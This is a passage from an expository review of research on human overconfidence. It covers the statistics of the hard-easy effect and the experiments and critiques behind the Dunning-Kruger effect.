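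When they sorted the samples by mean confidence instead of accuracy, the slope was no longer reliably different from zero. Overconfidence scores scattered around zero for representative samples and around a higher value for selected samples, whether confidence was high or low. This is the reversal that Erev and colleagues had described, now for whole tests. This analysis isn't a very strong test of calibration, though, because mean confidence differed little between samples, with a standard deviation of only 4 points.

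### Why almost everyone shows the effect

Merkle took a different approach in 2009 and asked under what conditions the effect could fail to appear. Let d be the proportion correct on a test, f the mean confidence and OC the overconfidence score, f − d. Across several tests, there is a hard-easy effect if d and OC have a negative covariance, meaning that one tends to fall as the other rises. Since OC is f − d, this covariance equals the covariance of d and f minus the variance of d. The covariance of d and f is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations (sd), and the variance of d is its standard deviation squared. Taking out the factor that the two terms share gives:

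cov(d, OC) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

If accuracy varies at all, sd(d) is positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. The hard-easy effect appears whenever sd(f) × corr(d, f) is smaller than sd(d). Since a correlation can't be larger than 1, this always happens when confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of d gives the slope:

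slope = corr(d, f) × sd(f) / sd(d) − 1

The first term is how many points confidence rises for each point of accuracy. If it is below 1, there is a hard-easy effect. In the representative samples that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, the standard deviation was 4 points for confidence and 7 points for accuracy. Even if confidence and accuracy had been perfectly correlated, the slope would have been about −0.4.

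Merkle mentions the occasional undergraduate who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. Someone who answers without thinking has confidence that is unrelated to the questions, so the correlation is zero and the covariance is −var(d). They therefore show a hard-easy effect on any set of tests where their accuracy varies.

A perfectly calibrated judge, at the other extreme, reports 80% confidence on an item exactly when they have an 80% chance of being right. Their score on any one test will still differ from their average confidence by some amount of luck, ε, so d = f + ε and OC = f − d = −ε. Because the luck is independent of their confidence, the covariance of OC and d is −var(ε), again negative. The tests on which they were lucky look easy and make them look underconfident, as in the four-row example.

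For judges between these extremes, Merkle used an error model like the one behind the scale-end correction. Each answer has a true chance t of being right, which the judge knows, and reported confidence is t plus a random error with variance σ². Both accuracy and confidence vary because t differs between questions. Accuracy also varies because each answer turns out either right or wrong, which adds a variance of t(1 − t), while confidence varies because of the reporting error. So confidence varies less than accuracy whenever

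σ² < the average of t(1 − t)

If the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average is 0.167. The error variance would have to be at least that large for the guaranteed effect to disappear. That is a standard deviation of 41 points on a 50-point scale. Estimates of the error variance from real data range from 0.015 to 0.03, which are standard deviations of about 12 to 17 points. Merkle tried several other spreads of difficulty, and the threshold stayed well above these estimates unless the judge was nearly certain about every question. In simulations, 353,349 of 353,495 data sets showed the effect, and all the exceptions came from the most extreme difficulty settings.

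The result assumes that the judge's private probabilities are correct and that the errors are random, average out to zero and are equally large on every question. The derivation ignores the ends of the scale, which works against the conclusion, but the simulations include them. The result also assumes that all the tests' questions come from one pool, so the tests differ in difficulty only by chance.

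This last assumption greatly affects the size of the effect, but not its sign. With true chances spread evenly from 50% to 100% and no reporting error, a perfect judge would have a slope of −0.89 across such tests. But if the tests were also designed to differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 15 points in true difficulty, the same judge's slope on 50-question tests would be only about −0.1. Averaging over many people would bring the slope even closer to zero, if they were lucky and unlucky on different questions.

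The 1977 experiments were designed to differ in this way. Accuracy ranged over 49 points and confidence over 21, with a correlation of 0.91. If we use the ranges as rough substitutes for the standard deviations, the formula gives a slope of about −0.6. Luck in individual answers can't produce a slope that steep in group averages, so most of it has to come from the choice of questions, the ends of the scale, regression across topics or people's judgment.

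Merkle concludes that we can't use the effect to distinguish good judges from bad ones, or one theory of confidence from another. This seems right if we know only that the effect is present, but a slope much steeper than noise would produce could still be informative.

The formula also helps explain the reversals that Gigerenzer and colleagues had cited, in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests. Merkle replies that two tests are too few to estimate a covariance and that a pair can go against a clear overall trend. For the same reason, a single pair of tests that fits the hard-easy pattern is weak evidence for the effect.

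### Bias hidden in the error term

Some researchers still thought that the effect reflected how people form their confidence. Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) relied on the signal-detection account, in which the cut-offs between confidence levels do not move far enough when the questions get harder or easier. On that account, the effect would remain however many questions people answered, because they use the same words or numbers to express confidence based on evidence of different quality. Juslin and colleagues respond that the hard-easy effect was the main support for this model, and that their corrections leave little of the effect.

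However, the scale-end correction only works if the error it removes is random. Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt challenged this assumption in a 2008 paper, *Response error and processing biases in confidence judgment*, by showing that the error model can reproduce data from the cut-off model and data from people who give too little weight to the answer they did not choose. A model that fits nearly perfectly, as the one from Uppsala did, may therefore include a systematic bias in its error term. According to Merkle, the usual estimates of the error variance probably contain both random error and systematic bias.

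If so, the Uppsala correction removed some real bias along with the noise, and the final slope of −0.20 is too flat. Olsson, Juslin and Winman (2008) replied to the criticism in *The role of random error in confidence judgment*. According to Merkle, both sides discuss how surprisingly large the estimated error is. An error of 14 points is a lot for someone who is only turning a private judgment into a number.

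An earlier experiment by Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, gives more direct evidence of a bias. They suspected that people settle on the answer that feels more familiar, explain to themselves why it is true and barely consider the alternative. If so, confidence should hardly depend on how plausible the wrong answer is.

They gave 184 students a 30-question quiz about personal finance and varied only the wrong answers offered. One question asked which insurance covers damage to your own car if you cause an accident. The right answer was "collision". Some students saw it next to "liability", which 35% of high-school seniors had picked in an earlier survey, and others next to "comprehensive", which 10.5% had picked. Each student got the more tempting wrong answer on half of the questions, chosen at random.

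In the standard format, where students chose an answer and then rated their confidence, the less tempting alternatives raised accuracy by 0.68 standard deviations but confidence by only 0.15. In percentage points, accuracy rose by roughly 11 and confidence by about one or less. In a second experiment with 141 students, accuracy rose by 0.68 standard deviations and confidence by 0.03.

Other students chose an answer and then separately judged how likely each of the two options was to be true, as if it were the only one they had seen. The researchers combined the two judgments into a single confidence level. In the first experiment, the change now shifted confidence by 0.67 standard deviations, about as much as it shifted accuracy. In the second, it shifted confidence by 0.13, or by 0.40 when students also had to write down why each option might be true. Overconfidence fell in both experiments.

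Linear dependency can't explain the weak response in the standard format, because the seniors' answers determined which alternatives counted as hard. The scale-end effect is too small to explain why confidence stayed almost flat. Sieck and colleagues add that error models don't predict that the form of the question would matter this much.

The difficult alternatives were selected because they had misled the most students before, so the result may not apply to questions that are hard for other reasons. The size of the hard-easy effect also did not differ significantly between the formats in either experiment, although it looked somewhat smaller with separate judgments in the second.

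### Evidence of real insensitivity to difficulty

Juslin and colleagues proposed a strict standard, under which evidence of an overconfidence bias must show that people are overconfident at most levels of accuracy, including above 75%, where the artefacts push towards underconfidence. They could not find any study in which people answered more than 75% of representative questions correctly and were still significantly overconfident. They also pointed out that Griffin and Tversky tested only topics on which people got 68% or less of the answers right. By the same logic, repeatedly testing people on very easy questions could prove that they have an underconfidence bias.

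This is a good standard for a general tendency to be overconfident, but it would miss insensitivity to difficulty. Someone who reports 75% confidence on every question is completely insensitive to difficulty. They would never meet the standard, because they are overconfident when they get fewer than 75% right and underconfident when they get more.

"Insensitivity" also has more than one meaning. Merkle notes that it can mean only that mean confidence varies less than accuracy, which restates the pattern without explaining it. Gigerenzer and colleagues used it to mean an inability to estimate one's total score, and concluded that their students were not insensitive. Someone could estimate their total score well and still have mean confidence that varies less than their accuracy, or the reverse.

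To show real insensitivity to difficulty, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the answers they are scoring. They can use other people's answers, as in the finance quiz, or a separate set of questions. The best test changes only the difficulty of the task, covers many levels of difficulty, and uses questions that are not all misleading. Researchers must then find that confidence changes less with difficulty than it would for a judge with correct private probabilities and the same amount of reporting noise.

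That comparison requires an estimate of the noise that does not already assume the judge is unbiased. One way is to ask people the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first rating, since random error will differ between the two occasions but a stable bias will not. Another is to control the strength of the evidence. In *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, Guggenmos (2022) accepts that random error alone can explain the classic hard-easy effect, and fits a model with separate terms for noise and bias. He uses tasks in which people sort images or other stimuli into two categories and the experimenter knows how strong each stimulus is, which is not possible with trivia questions.

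The general-knowledge data rule out only the possibility that confidence did not change with difficulty at all. That would give a slope of −1 before any correction, however noisy the accuracy scores were, and the slope for all representative samples was −0.53, with a margin of 0.15. Perfect private judgment with the estimated reporting error would give a slope of −0.22. After Juslin and colleagues corrected their own samples for linear dependency, the slope was −0.42, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.15, which includes −0.22. People in these studies may therefore have adjusted their confidence to difficulty much less than they should have, or as well as that amount of reporting error allows.

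## Kruger and Dunning's experiments and the first objections (1999 to 2008)

While other researchers argued about hard questions, Justin Kruger and David Dunning at Cornell University studied people with little skill at a task. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) presents their work as an extension of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's. A task can be difficult because it demands a lot or because the person lacks the skill for it, and Kruger and Dunning expected a lot of overconfidence in both cases.

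Kruger and Dunning also proposed a cause. They argued that in many fields, people need the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and fail to notice them. Since people usually give the answer that seems best to them, a person who can't see their own mistakes will think they did well.

Kruger and Dunning did not expect the effect in every task. A bad golfer can know exactly how to play a shot and still play it badly, because golf takes more than knowledge. People also need to know enough about a task to come up with an answer that seems plausible before they overestimate their ability. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, for example.

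### Jokes, logic and grammar

Kruger and Dunning tested four groups of Cornell undergraduates. The first group rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their score was how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The second answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admissions test, and the third answered 20 grammar questions. The fourth solved ten logic puzzles about cards. All the students then rated their ability as a percentile among their fellow students. All but the joke group also estimated their percentile on the test and how many questions they had got right.

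The table shows the results for the bottom quarter of each group.

| Test | Students in whole group | Actual percentile | Self-rated ability | Estimated percentile on test | Correct answers | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th | not asked | – | – |
| Logic questions | 45 | 12th | 68th | 62nd | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 61st | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
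| Card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 53rd | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

Averaged over the four studies, the bottom quarter of students scored at about the 12th percentile and put their ability at the 62nd. The top quarter underrated themselves, but by a smaller margin. On the three tests where students estimated their percentile, the top quarter scored between the 86th and 90th percentiles and guessed between the 68th and 79th.

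Kruger and Dunning think the two errors have different causes. Poor performers are wrong about themselves, in their view, while top performers know roughly how well they did but wrongly assume that everyone else did well too. The grammar results fit this explanation, since the top quarter got 16.4 questions right and estimated 16.9. The logic results don't fit it, because the top quarter got 16.9 right but estimated 14.0, slightly less than the 14.2 that the bottom quarter estimated. The groups were small, with 13 and 11 students, but on this test the best students seem to have known no more about their own scores than the worst.

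### Grading other people's tests

If people need skill to recognise a good answer, poor performers should also be bad at judging other people's work. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters and gave each of them five other participants' tests to grade. They told the students that the tests reflected the range of scores in the whole group.

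The grades that the top quarter gave correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. This is some of the better evidence for the theory because it doesn't depend on self-ratings, so regression in those ratings can't explain why weak students are worse at grading a stranger's test.

The students then looked at their own test again and gave new self-ratings. The top quarter raised their estimated percentile, as expected if they had been overrating the others. The bottom quarter did not significantly change theirs, although most of the tests they had just graded were better than their own. Kruger and Dunning conclude that people with little skill can't learn much about themselves from watching others, because they don't recognise better work.

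### Ten minutes of training in logic

In the study with the card puzzles, Kruger and Dunning changed people's skill to see whether their self-ratings would change too. A typical puzzle showed four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Turning over the 7 is tempting but doesn't test the rule, which allows any letter on the back of an odd number.

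After the students took the test and rated themselves, a randomly chosen half read a short guide to solving such problems. The others spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again.

Among the bottom quarter, the 19 students who had read the guide lowered their estimated percentile on the test from the 51st to the 32nd and their estimated number of correct answers from 5.3 to 1.0. They still put their general logical ability at the 44th percentile, down from the 55th. The 18 untrained students kept their percentile estimates the same and raised their estimated number of correct answers from 5.8 to 6.3.

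The experiment shows that these students misjudged their answers partly because they didn't know how to solve the puzzles. But the puzzles were especially well suited to showing this. The bottom quarter got almost everything wrong, probably because they used the same mistaken method each time, so learning the right one was much like seeing the answer key. A ten-minute guide to grammar or medicine would not expose all of someone's mistakes.

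Kruger and Dunning also argued that the students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones explained the link between low scores and inflated self-ratings. They measured this ability by how many of the ten answers a student correctly marked as right or wrong, and found that it predicted overestimation even among students with equal test scores. For the weakest students, this is close to circular, because the measure nearly restates their estimate of their own score. If all ten of a student's answers are wrong, the number marked correctly is ten minus the number the student believes are right. The untrained bottom quarter thought they had 6.3 right and marked 3.5 correctly, while the trained ones thought they had 1.0 right and marked 9.3 correctly. In both groups, the number marked correctly was close to ten minus the estimated score.

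### Regression and feeling better than average

Kruger and Dunning knew that regression to the mean would produce some of their pattern, but they gave two reasons for thinking it was not the main cause. First, regression alone should make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom quarter, but the bottom quarter's errors were almost four times as large. Second, regression should not change when people receive training after the test.

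Joachim Krueger (a different person from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller responded to the first argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). People in general tend to rate themselves above average, and Krueger and Mueller argued that this tendency and regression together are enough to produce large errors among the lowest scorers and small errors among the highest scorers.

Suppose everyone estimates their percentile by the same rule:

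estimate = 66 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The average estimate is then the 66th percentile, as in the joke study. A person at the 12th percentile guesses the 58th, which is 46 points too high, and a person at the 88th guesses the 74th, which is 14 points too low. The error at the bottom is more than three times as large, although both people's estimates track their actual standing equally weakly. Without the general tendency, the rule would start from 50 instead of 66, and the same two people would guess the 42nd and 58th percentiles, each wrong by 30 points.

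In their own data, Krueger and Mueller found that the errors became symmetrical when they statistically removed either regression or the general tendency to rate oneself above average. They also tested several variables that might mediate the effect of low skill on self-ratings, as Kruger and Dunning's theory requires, but none did. If anything, top performers were more likely to make the mistake of ignoring their own estimates of how others had done when predicting their rank.

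Luck on the test causes some of the regression, through the same linear dependency that inflates the hard-easy effect. When Krueger and Mueller corrected two data sets for unreliable test scores, much of the misjudgment by the lowest and highest scorers disappeared, according to *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Kruger and Dunning co-wrote.

In a 2002 reply, Kruger and Dunning objected that Krueger and Mueller had used unreliable tests and unsuitable measures of people's ability to judge answers, and that their account could not explain the training experiment. The complaint about measures is fair, since noisy measures can easily hide a real effect. The training experiment supports Kruger and Dunning less than they suggest. Regression occurs because people's estimates predict their scores imperfectly, and teaching people to solve the puzzles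 improves those estimates. Training should therefore also help if everyone judges themselves from imperfect information. It did help the top quarter too, whose estimates of their own percentile rose from the 78th to the 87th.

### Tests on which the best performers are further off

Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman raised a different objection in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006). They argued that nobody is good at judging how they rank against others, and that everyone's estimate depends mostly on how difficult the task feels. People who find a task easy believe they did better than most, and people who find it hard believe they did worse, because they don't take enough account of others finding it easy or hard too.

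As a simplified example, suppose that everyone who takes a test guesses the same percentile, whatever their skill.

| How the test feels | Everyone's guess | Error of someone at the 12th percentile | Error of someone at the 88th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65th | +53 | −23 |
| In between | 50th | +38 | −38 |
| Hard | 35th | +23 | −53 |

The Dunning-Kruger pattern appears on the easy test and reverses on the hard one. Burson and colleagues found much the same in three studies with tasks such as trivia quizzes and a word game. People's estimates depended mostly on whether they had received an easy or a hard version, and little on their actual performance. On moderately hard tasks, the best and worst performers misjudged their rank about equally, and on harder tasks the best performers misjudged theirs more.

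Ehrlinger and colleagues reply that the 1999 tests were not easy. Average scores ranged from 49% to 66%, and the bottom quarter got only 3% of the card puzzles right. But Burson and colleagues' argument is about how hard a test feels, and the card puzzles evidently felt much easier than they were, since the students thought they had solved 6.6 out of ten but had solved 4.9.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also object that experimenters had chosen these tasks to seem especially easy or hard, and that people had little experience with them. This resembles Gigerenzer and colleagues' complaint about trick questions. If the choice of task determines whether the best or the worst performers look more mistaken, researchers need tasks from everyday life.

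### Exams, debates and cash prizes

Ehrlinger and colleagues therefore asked 124 psychology students at the end of a real exam to estimate their results. The bottom quarter scored at the 15th percentile and guessed the 61st. They also thought they had 30.4 points out of 40 when they had 22.2. The top quarter scored at the 87th percentile and guessed the 73rd, but underestimated their scores by only about two points.

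To correct for luck, the researchers used a second exam five weeks later. The students' percentiles on the two exams correlated at 0.52, which serves as a measure of the exam's reliability. The standard correction divides the slope of the line relating estimates to results by this number. The top quarter's estimates were about 12 points higher than the bottom quarter's, while their actual percentiles were 72 points apart, which gives a slope of about 0.17. Dividing by 0.52 raises it to about 0.32. At the 15th percentile, the corrected line gives an estimate only about 5 points lower, so Ehrlinger and colleagues conclude that unreliability explains very little of the overestimation.

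However, the corrected line applies to students whose true standing is the 15th percentile, and many of the students who scored there were better than that but did unusually badly that day. With a correlation of 0.52, the regression formula predicts that a group at the 15th percentile on one exam will average about the 32nd on the next. The bottom quarter's guess of the 61st was 29 points above that prediction, compared with 46 points above its actual score, so luck could account for about 17 points. The class as a whole also overrated itself by 19 points, guessing the 68th percentile on average when its actual average was the 49th. On this rough calculation, luck and general overrating, the two factors that Krueger and Mueller proposed, cover about 36 of the 46 points. The remaining 10 could come from a special lack of insight among weak students, or from everyone knowing their standing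 imperfectly.

A second study took place at a college debating tournament, where teams did not learn their results until after all six preliminary rounds. The bottom quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The judges' scores had a reliability of 0.85, much higher than the exam's, and correcting for unreliability made almost no difference to how much weak debaters overrated their scores, so luck is a poor explanation here. But the top quarter also thought they had won 95% of their debates when they had won 77%, so much of the error was general optimism.

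Ehrlinger and colleagues tested whether poor performers know how badly they did but don't want to admit it. They gave 46 participants at a shooting competition a ten-question test on gun safety. Some could double their $5 payment if their average stated confidence was within 5 percentage points of their actual score. The money did not make people's self-assessments more accurate. It made the weakest performers more overconfident about their percentile and perhaps about single answers, though the increase for single answers was not statistically significant.

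The researchers then showed students a small pile of hundred-dollar bills and offered them up to $100 for correctly estimating how many of 20 logic questions they had got right. Nobody won the full amount. In a third experiment, some students expected to have to explain their answers to a professor, but this didn't improve their estimates either. The groups were small, with 42 to 57 people in total, but the results agree with the German cities experiment, in which neither a warning nor the offer of champagne reduced overconfidence.

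These experiments make boasting an unlikely explanation. They don't help much in deciding whether Kruger and Dunning or their critics are right, because both sides think people lack information about their performance, and paying people doesn't give them that information.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also tried to find the source of errors about rank. They reanalysed the new exam and the three 1999 studies in which students had estimated both their own score and the average score. First they calculated how much weight students gave to each when estimating their percentile. Then they replaced the students' guesses about their own scores with the true ones. This lowered the bottom quarter's average estimate from the 58th percentile to the 28th, much closer to their actual 13th. Correcting their guesses about the average score would have made them more overconfident, because they had overestimated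 that score too.

So the bottom quarter's main error was overestimating their own scores, as Kruger and Dunning had said. It is puzzling, though, that these students placed themselves above the middle when asked for a percentile, because they also thought they had done slightly worse than the average student. On average, they believed they had got 66% of the questions right and that others had got 70%, and their estimate for themselves was the lower of the two in all four studies.

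### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy thought that much of the confusion came from using the word "overconfidence" for different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) separates overestimation of one's own score, overplacement of oneself relative to others, and overprecision, which is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, when people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, they usually give one that is too narrow, which is overprecision.

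About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found dealt with overestimation (of one's own performance) and only about 5% with overplacement (of oneself relative to others). The two tend to move in opposite directions as tasks get harder, rather than rising and falling together as they should if they had the same cause, such as a wish to feel good about oneself, as researchers often assumed. Hard tasks make people overestimate their scores but believe they are worse than others. In one study, participants gave themselves, on average, only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, such as driving for an experienced driver, people tend to think they are better than most.

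Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about how others did. The less information they have, the closer their estimates stay to what they expected beforehand. Their estimates of themselves therefore move only part of the way towards the truth, and their estimates of others move less.

Suppose that before a quiz, people expect everyone to score 5 out of 10. Afterwards, they move their estimate of their own score halfway towards their true score, and their estimate of other people's scores a quarter of the way. If the quiz is hard and someone gets 2, they estimate 3.5 for themselves and 4.25 for others. They overestimate their own score by 1.5 points but still think they did worse than others. If the quiz is easy and they get 8, they estimate 6.5 for themselves and 5.75 for others. They underestimate their own score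 by 1.5 points but still think they did better than others.

Moore and Healy derive this from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In their model, a score has two parts: how easy the quiz is for everyone, and how much better or worse this person does than the average. After the quiz, the person has an impression of their score, which is right on average but contains random error. Call the variances of these three quantities v_quiz, v_person and v_error. If all three follow bell curves, a rational person moves from the expected score towards the impression by these fractions:

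for their own score: (v_quiz + v_person) / (v_quiz + v_person + v_error)

for someone else's score: v_quiz / (v_quiz + v_person + v_error)

The fraction for others is smaller because other people took the same quiz but don't share this person's skill or luck. Variances of 1, 1 and 2 give the half and the quarter in the example. The argument works even if people aren't perfectly rational, as long as their estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced, with the estimates for others closer to what they expected.

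The example can also produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern if the quiz is of ordinary difficulty and only the person's skill differs.

| Situation | Own score | Others' average | Estimate for self | Estimate for others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard quiz | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 | +1.5 | −0.75 |
| Easy quiz | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| Ordinary quiz, weak student | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.25 | +1.5 | +2.25 |
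| Ordinary quiz, strong student | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.75 | −1.5 | −2.25 |

Overplacement here is how much better than others people think they did, minus how much better they really did. The weak student believes they are 0.75 points behind when they are 3 points behind, so they overplace themselves by 2.25 points. They use the same reasoning as the strong student and have equally good information. Overestimation and overplacement rise together when we compare people on one quiz, but one rises as the other falls when we compare quizzes of different difficulty.

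In this simple version, though, the weak student never believes they are above average, whereas Kruger and Dunning's bottom quarter did, at least when they gave percentiles. Their estimates of correct answers, 66% for themselves and 70% for others, fit the model much better. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why people usually make larger errors when asked directly how they compare with others than when researchers calculate the comparison from two separate estimates.

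### Eighteen quizzes

To test the theory, Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before and after each quiz, the students gave a probability for every score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Moore and Healy paid them for doing well and for accurate probabilities.

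Before the quizzes, students expected an average of 5.36 correct answers for themselves and the same for the other person, so they showed no general tendency to feel superior. The table gives their average estimates after taking each quiz but before learning their score.

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
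| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

All four predicted errors appeared. Overestimation and overplacement were negatively correlated across the 18 quizzes (−0.64) but positively correlated among people taking the same quiz (+0.29). Students who were less certain of their own score, and so spread their probabilities over a wider range, made larger errors in the predicted direction. The errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds, although students received full feedback after each one.

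Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. The ranges that students were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time. Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain this, because a rational person with poor information should give wide ranges. Imperfect information therefore can't fully explain overconfidence.

The theory gives another reason why people seem less overconfident on representative questions than on selected ones. A random sample includes some very easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate their success. If the subject is familiar, they also have a better idea of which answers are right. Moore and Healy needed to control difficulty in their own experiment, so they could not use random samples, and their hard quizzes may have contained a higher share of trick questions than usual.

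A later experiment avoids this problem. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, had 183 people guess the weight of the person in each of ten photographs. For one group, a guess counted as right if it was within 40 pounds of the true weight, and for the other only if it was within 3 pounds. The group with the easy rule underestimated their scores by 1.9 points out of ten and slightly overplaced themselves. The group with the strict rule overestimated their scores by 1.3 points and slightly underplaced themselves. Because the groups differed only in how the researchers scored the guesses, trick questions can't explain the reversal.

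This makes Kruger and Dunning's causal claim more precise but does not refute it. Moore and Healy's model gives everyone's impression of their own score the same amount of error. If Kruger and Dunning are right, the error should be larger for people with less skill. The quiz results are weak evidence for this. Students' estimates moved 94% of the way from the score they had expected to their actual score on the easy quizzes, and 83% on the hard ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people can tell that they know the capital of the United States, but are less able to tell whether they have correctly named the best-selling album of all time. Some of the difference could also arise because someone who gets nothing right can only overestimate their score. The comparison is also between quizzes, not between students. Later researchers used better statistical corrections to examine whether weak students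 have a noisier impression of their performance than strong students on the same test.

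## What remains of the Dunning-Kruger effect after statistical correction (2016 to the present)

Much of the later argument about the Dunning-Kruger effect comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that people who do badly on a test overestimate how well they did. The second, which is stronger, is that they overestimate by more than we would expect if everyone judged themselves with the same imprecision and the same optimism. The third and strongest is Kruger and Dunning's explanation, that lack of skill itself makes people worse at monitoring their own performance. Since 2016 researchers have tested all three with larger samples and better statistical corrections. The evidence is good for the first claim, weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

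### One rule for everyone

The famous chart divides people into quarters by test score and compares the average percentile that people in each quarter guess for themselves with their actual average percentile. The actual averages are always 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. The table shows two hypothetical cases. In the first, the average guess is the 65th percentile at every skill level. In the second, the average guess rises by 0.3 points for every point of actual percentile.

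| Quarter | Actual percentile | Same guess for all | Error | Guess that rises with skill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 | 53.75 | +41.25 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 | 61.25 | +23.75 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 | 68.75 | +6.25 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 | 76.25 | −11.25 |

As Krueger and Mueller had argued, the bottom quarter can look far more mistaken about themselves than the top quarter even when everyone estimates their own performance by the same rule. Real data can fall between the two versions, as they did on the psychology exam that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied.

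Random numbers can produce most of the Dunning-Kruger chart. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) used them to model data from 1,154 people who had taken a science literacy test and rated their own competence. In a simple version, which one of the team explains at Social Science Space, they gave each of 1,154 fictional people a random test score and a random self-rating. The bottom quarter by test score had an average self-rating of 50, so it appeared to overestimate itself by 37.5 points. According to a McGill University article, the psychologist Patrick McKnight, who had been teaching the effect, repeated the simulation in other software and decided that the effect was an artefact.

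That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The simulation shows that the chart would look much the same whether only the lowest scorers lacked insight into their performance or everyone did. It can't show that real people judge themselves well, because its fictional people have no idea how they did.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the effect to the limits of the response scale, as Juslin and colleagues had done for part of the hard-easy effect. Halfway through a statistics exam, 665 students in Moscow predicted their grade out of 100, and earned a bonus point if they came within 3 points. In the model, a prediction is the actual grade plus a random error unrelated to skill. If the sum falls outside the scale, the student reports a number somewhat inside it.

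Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit and conclude that no psychological explanation is needed. But with the error they estimated from the predictions, a standard deviation of about 13 points, the ends of the scale affect only the predictions of students close to them. By my calculation from their estimates, a student with a grade of 5 would predict about 14 on average, while a student with a grade of 20 would predict about 21. To match the observed curve closely, they had to raise the error to about 30 points, more than twice the actual spread of the students' misses. The ends of the scale also can't explain why the bottom quarter in 1999 placed itself above the middle, because cutting off errors at the ends only moves the average guess towards the middle, and it would take optimism to move it further.

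### Overestimation when skill is measured separately

Critics also object that most studies use the same test score both to sort people and to calculate their overestimation, which makes the two measures linearly dependent. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call this double-dipping.

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out how much harm it does. They split a test score into skill and luck. If students predict their score from their own idea of their skill, then

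score = skill + luck

overestimation = overconfidence − luck

If b is the true slope of overconfidence on skill, a researcher who uses the score in place of skill will get a slope that is off by

−(1 + b) × (variance of luck / variance of scores)

If skill and overconfidence are unrelated and luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, the researcher finds a slope of −0.5 even though the true slope is zero.

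A second measure of skill can correct this. Krueger and Mueller had sorted people by a second test in 2002, but that test's own noise flattens the slope. Feld and colleagues note that scores on Krueger and Mueller's two tests correlated at only 0.56 for the easy version and 0.17 for the hard one, which may be why they found no effect. Feld and colleagues instead used the second measure as what economists call an instrument:

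b = cov(overestimation, second measure) / cov(score, second measure)

If the luck in the second measure is unrelated to skill, to overconfidence and to the luck in the first measure, it does not affect either covariance, and only real skill connects the two measures.

They applied this to 67 economics students in Maastricht, who had predicted their exam grade on a ten-point scale four weeks in advance. The second measure was the students' grade average from the previous year. The slope shrank from −0.77 to −0.60. The corrected line puts a student at the 10th percentile of skill about 1.8 grade points too high, and one at the 90th about 0.2 too low. (The paper prints 1.41 for the weaker student, which doesn't follow from its own coefficients.)

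So most of the pattern survived. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites the study as an answer to the charge of double-dipping, and it is a good one. But a slope of −0.60 means that predictions rise by 0.4 grade points for each point of skill, and this same rule applies to the whole class, as in the last columns of the table. The students also made their predictions before they had seen the exam, so the result doesn't show whether weak students fail to recognise wrong answers.

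*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) avoided double-dipping in another way. At the University of Edinburgh, 151 students and graduates attempted 48 visual puzzles that measured their skill, then another 90 that measured their overestimation. Less skilled participants overestimated themselves more, both in percentile rank (a correlation of −0.57) and in score (−0.43).

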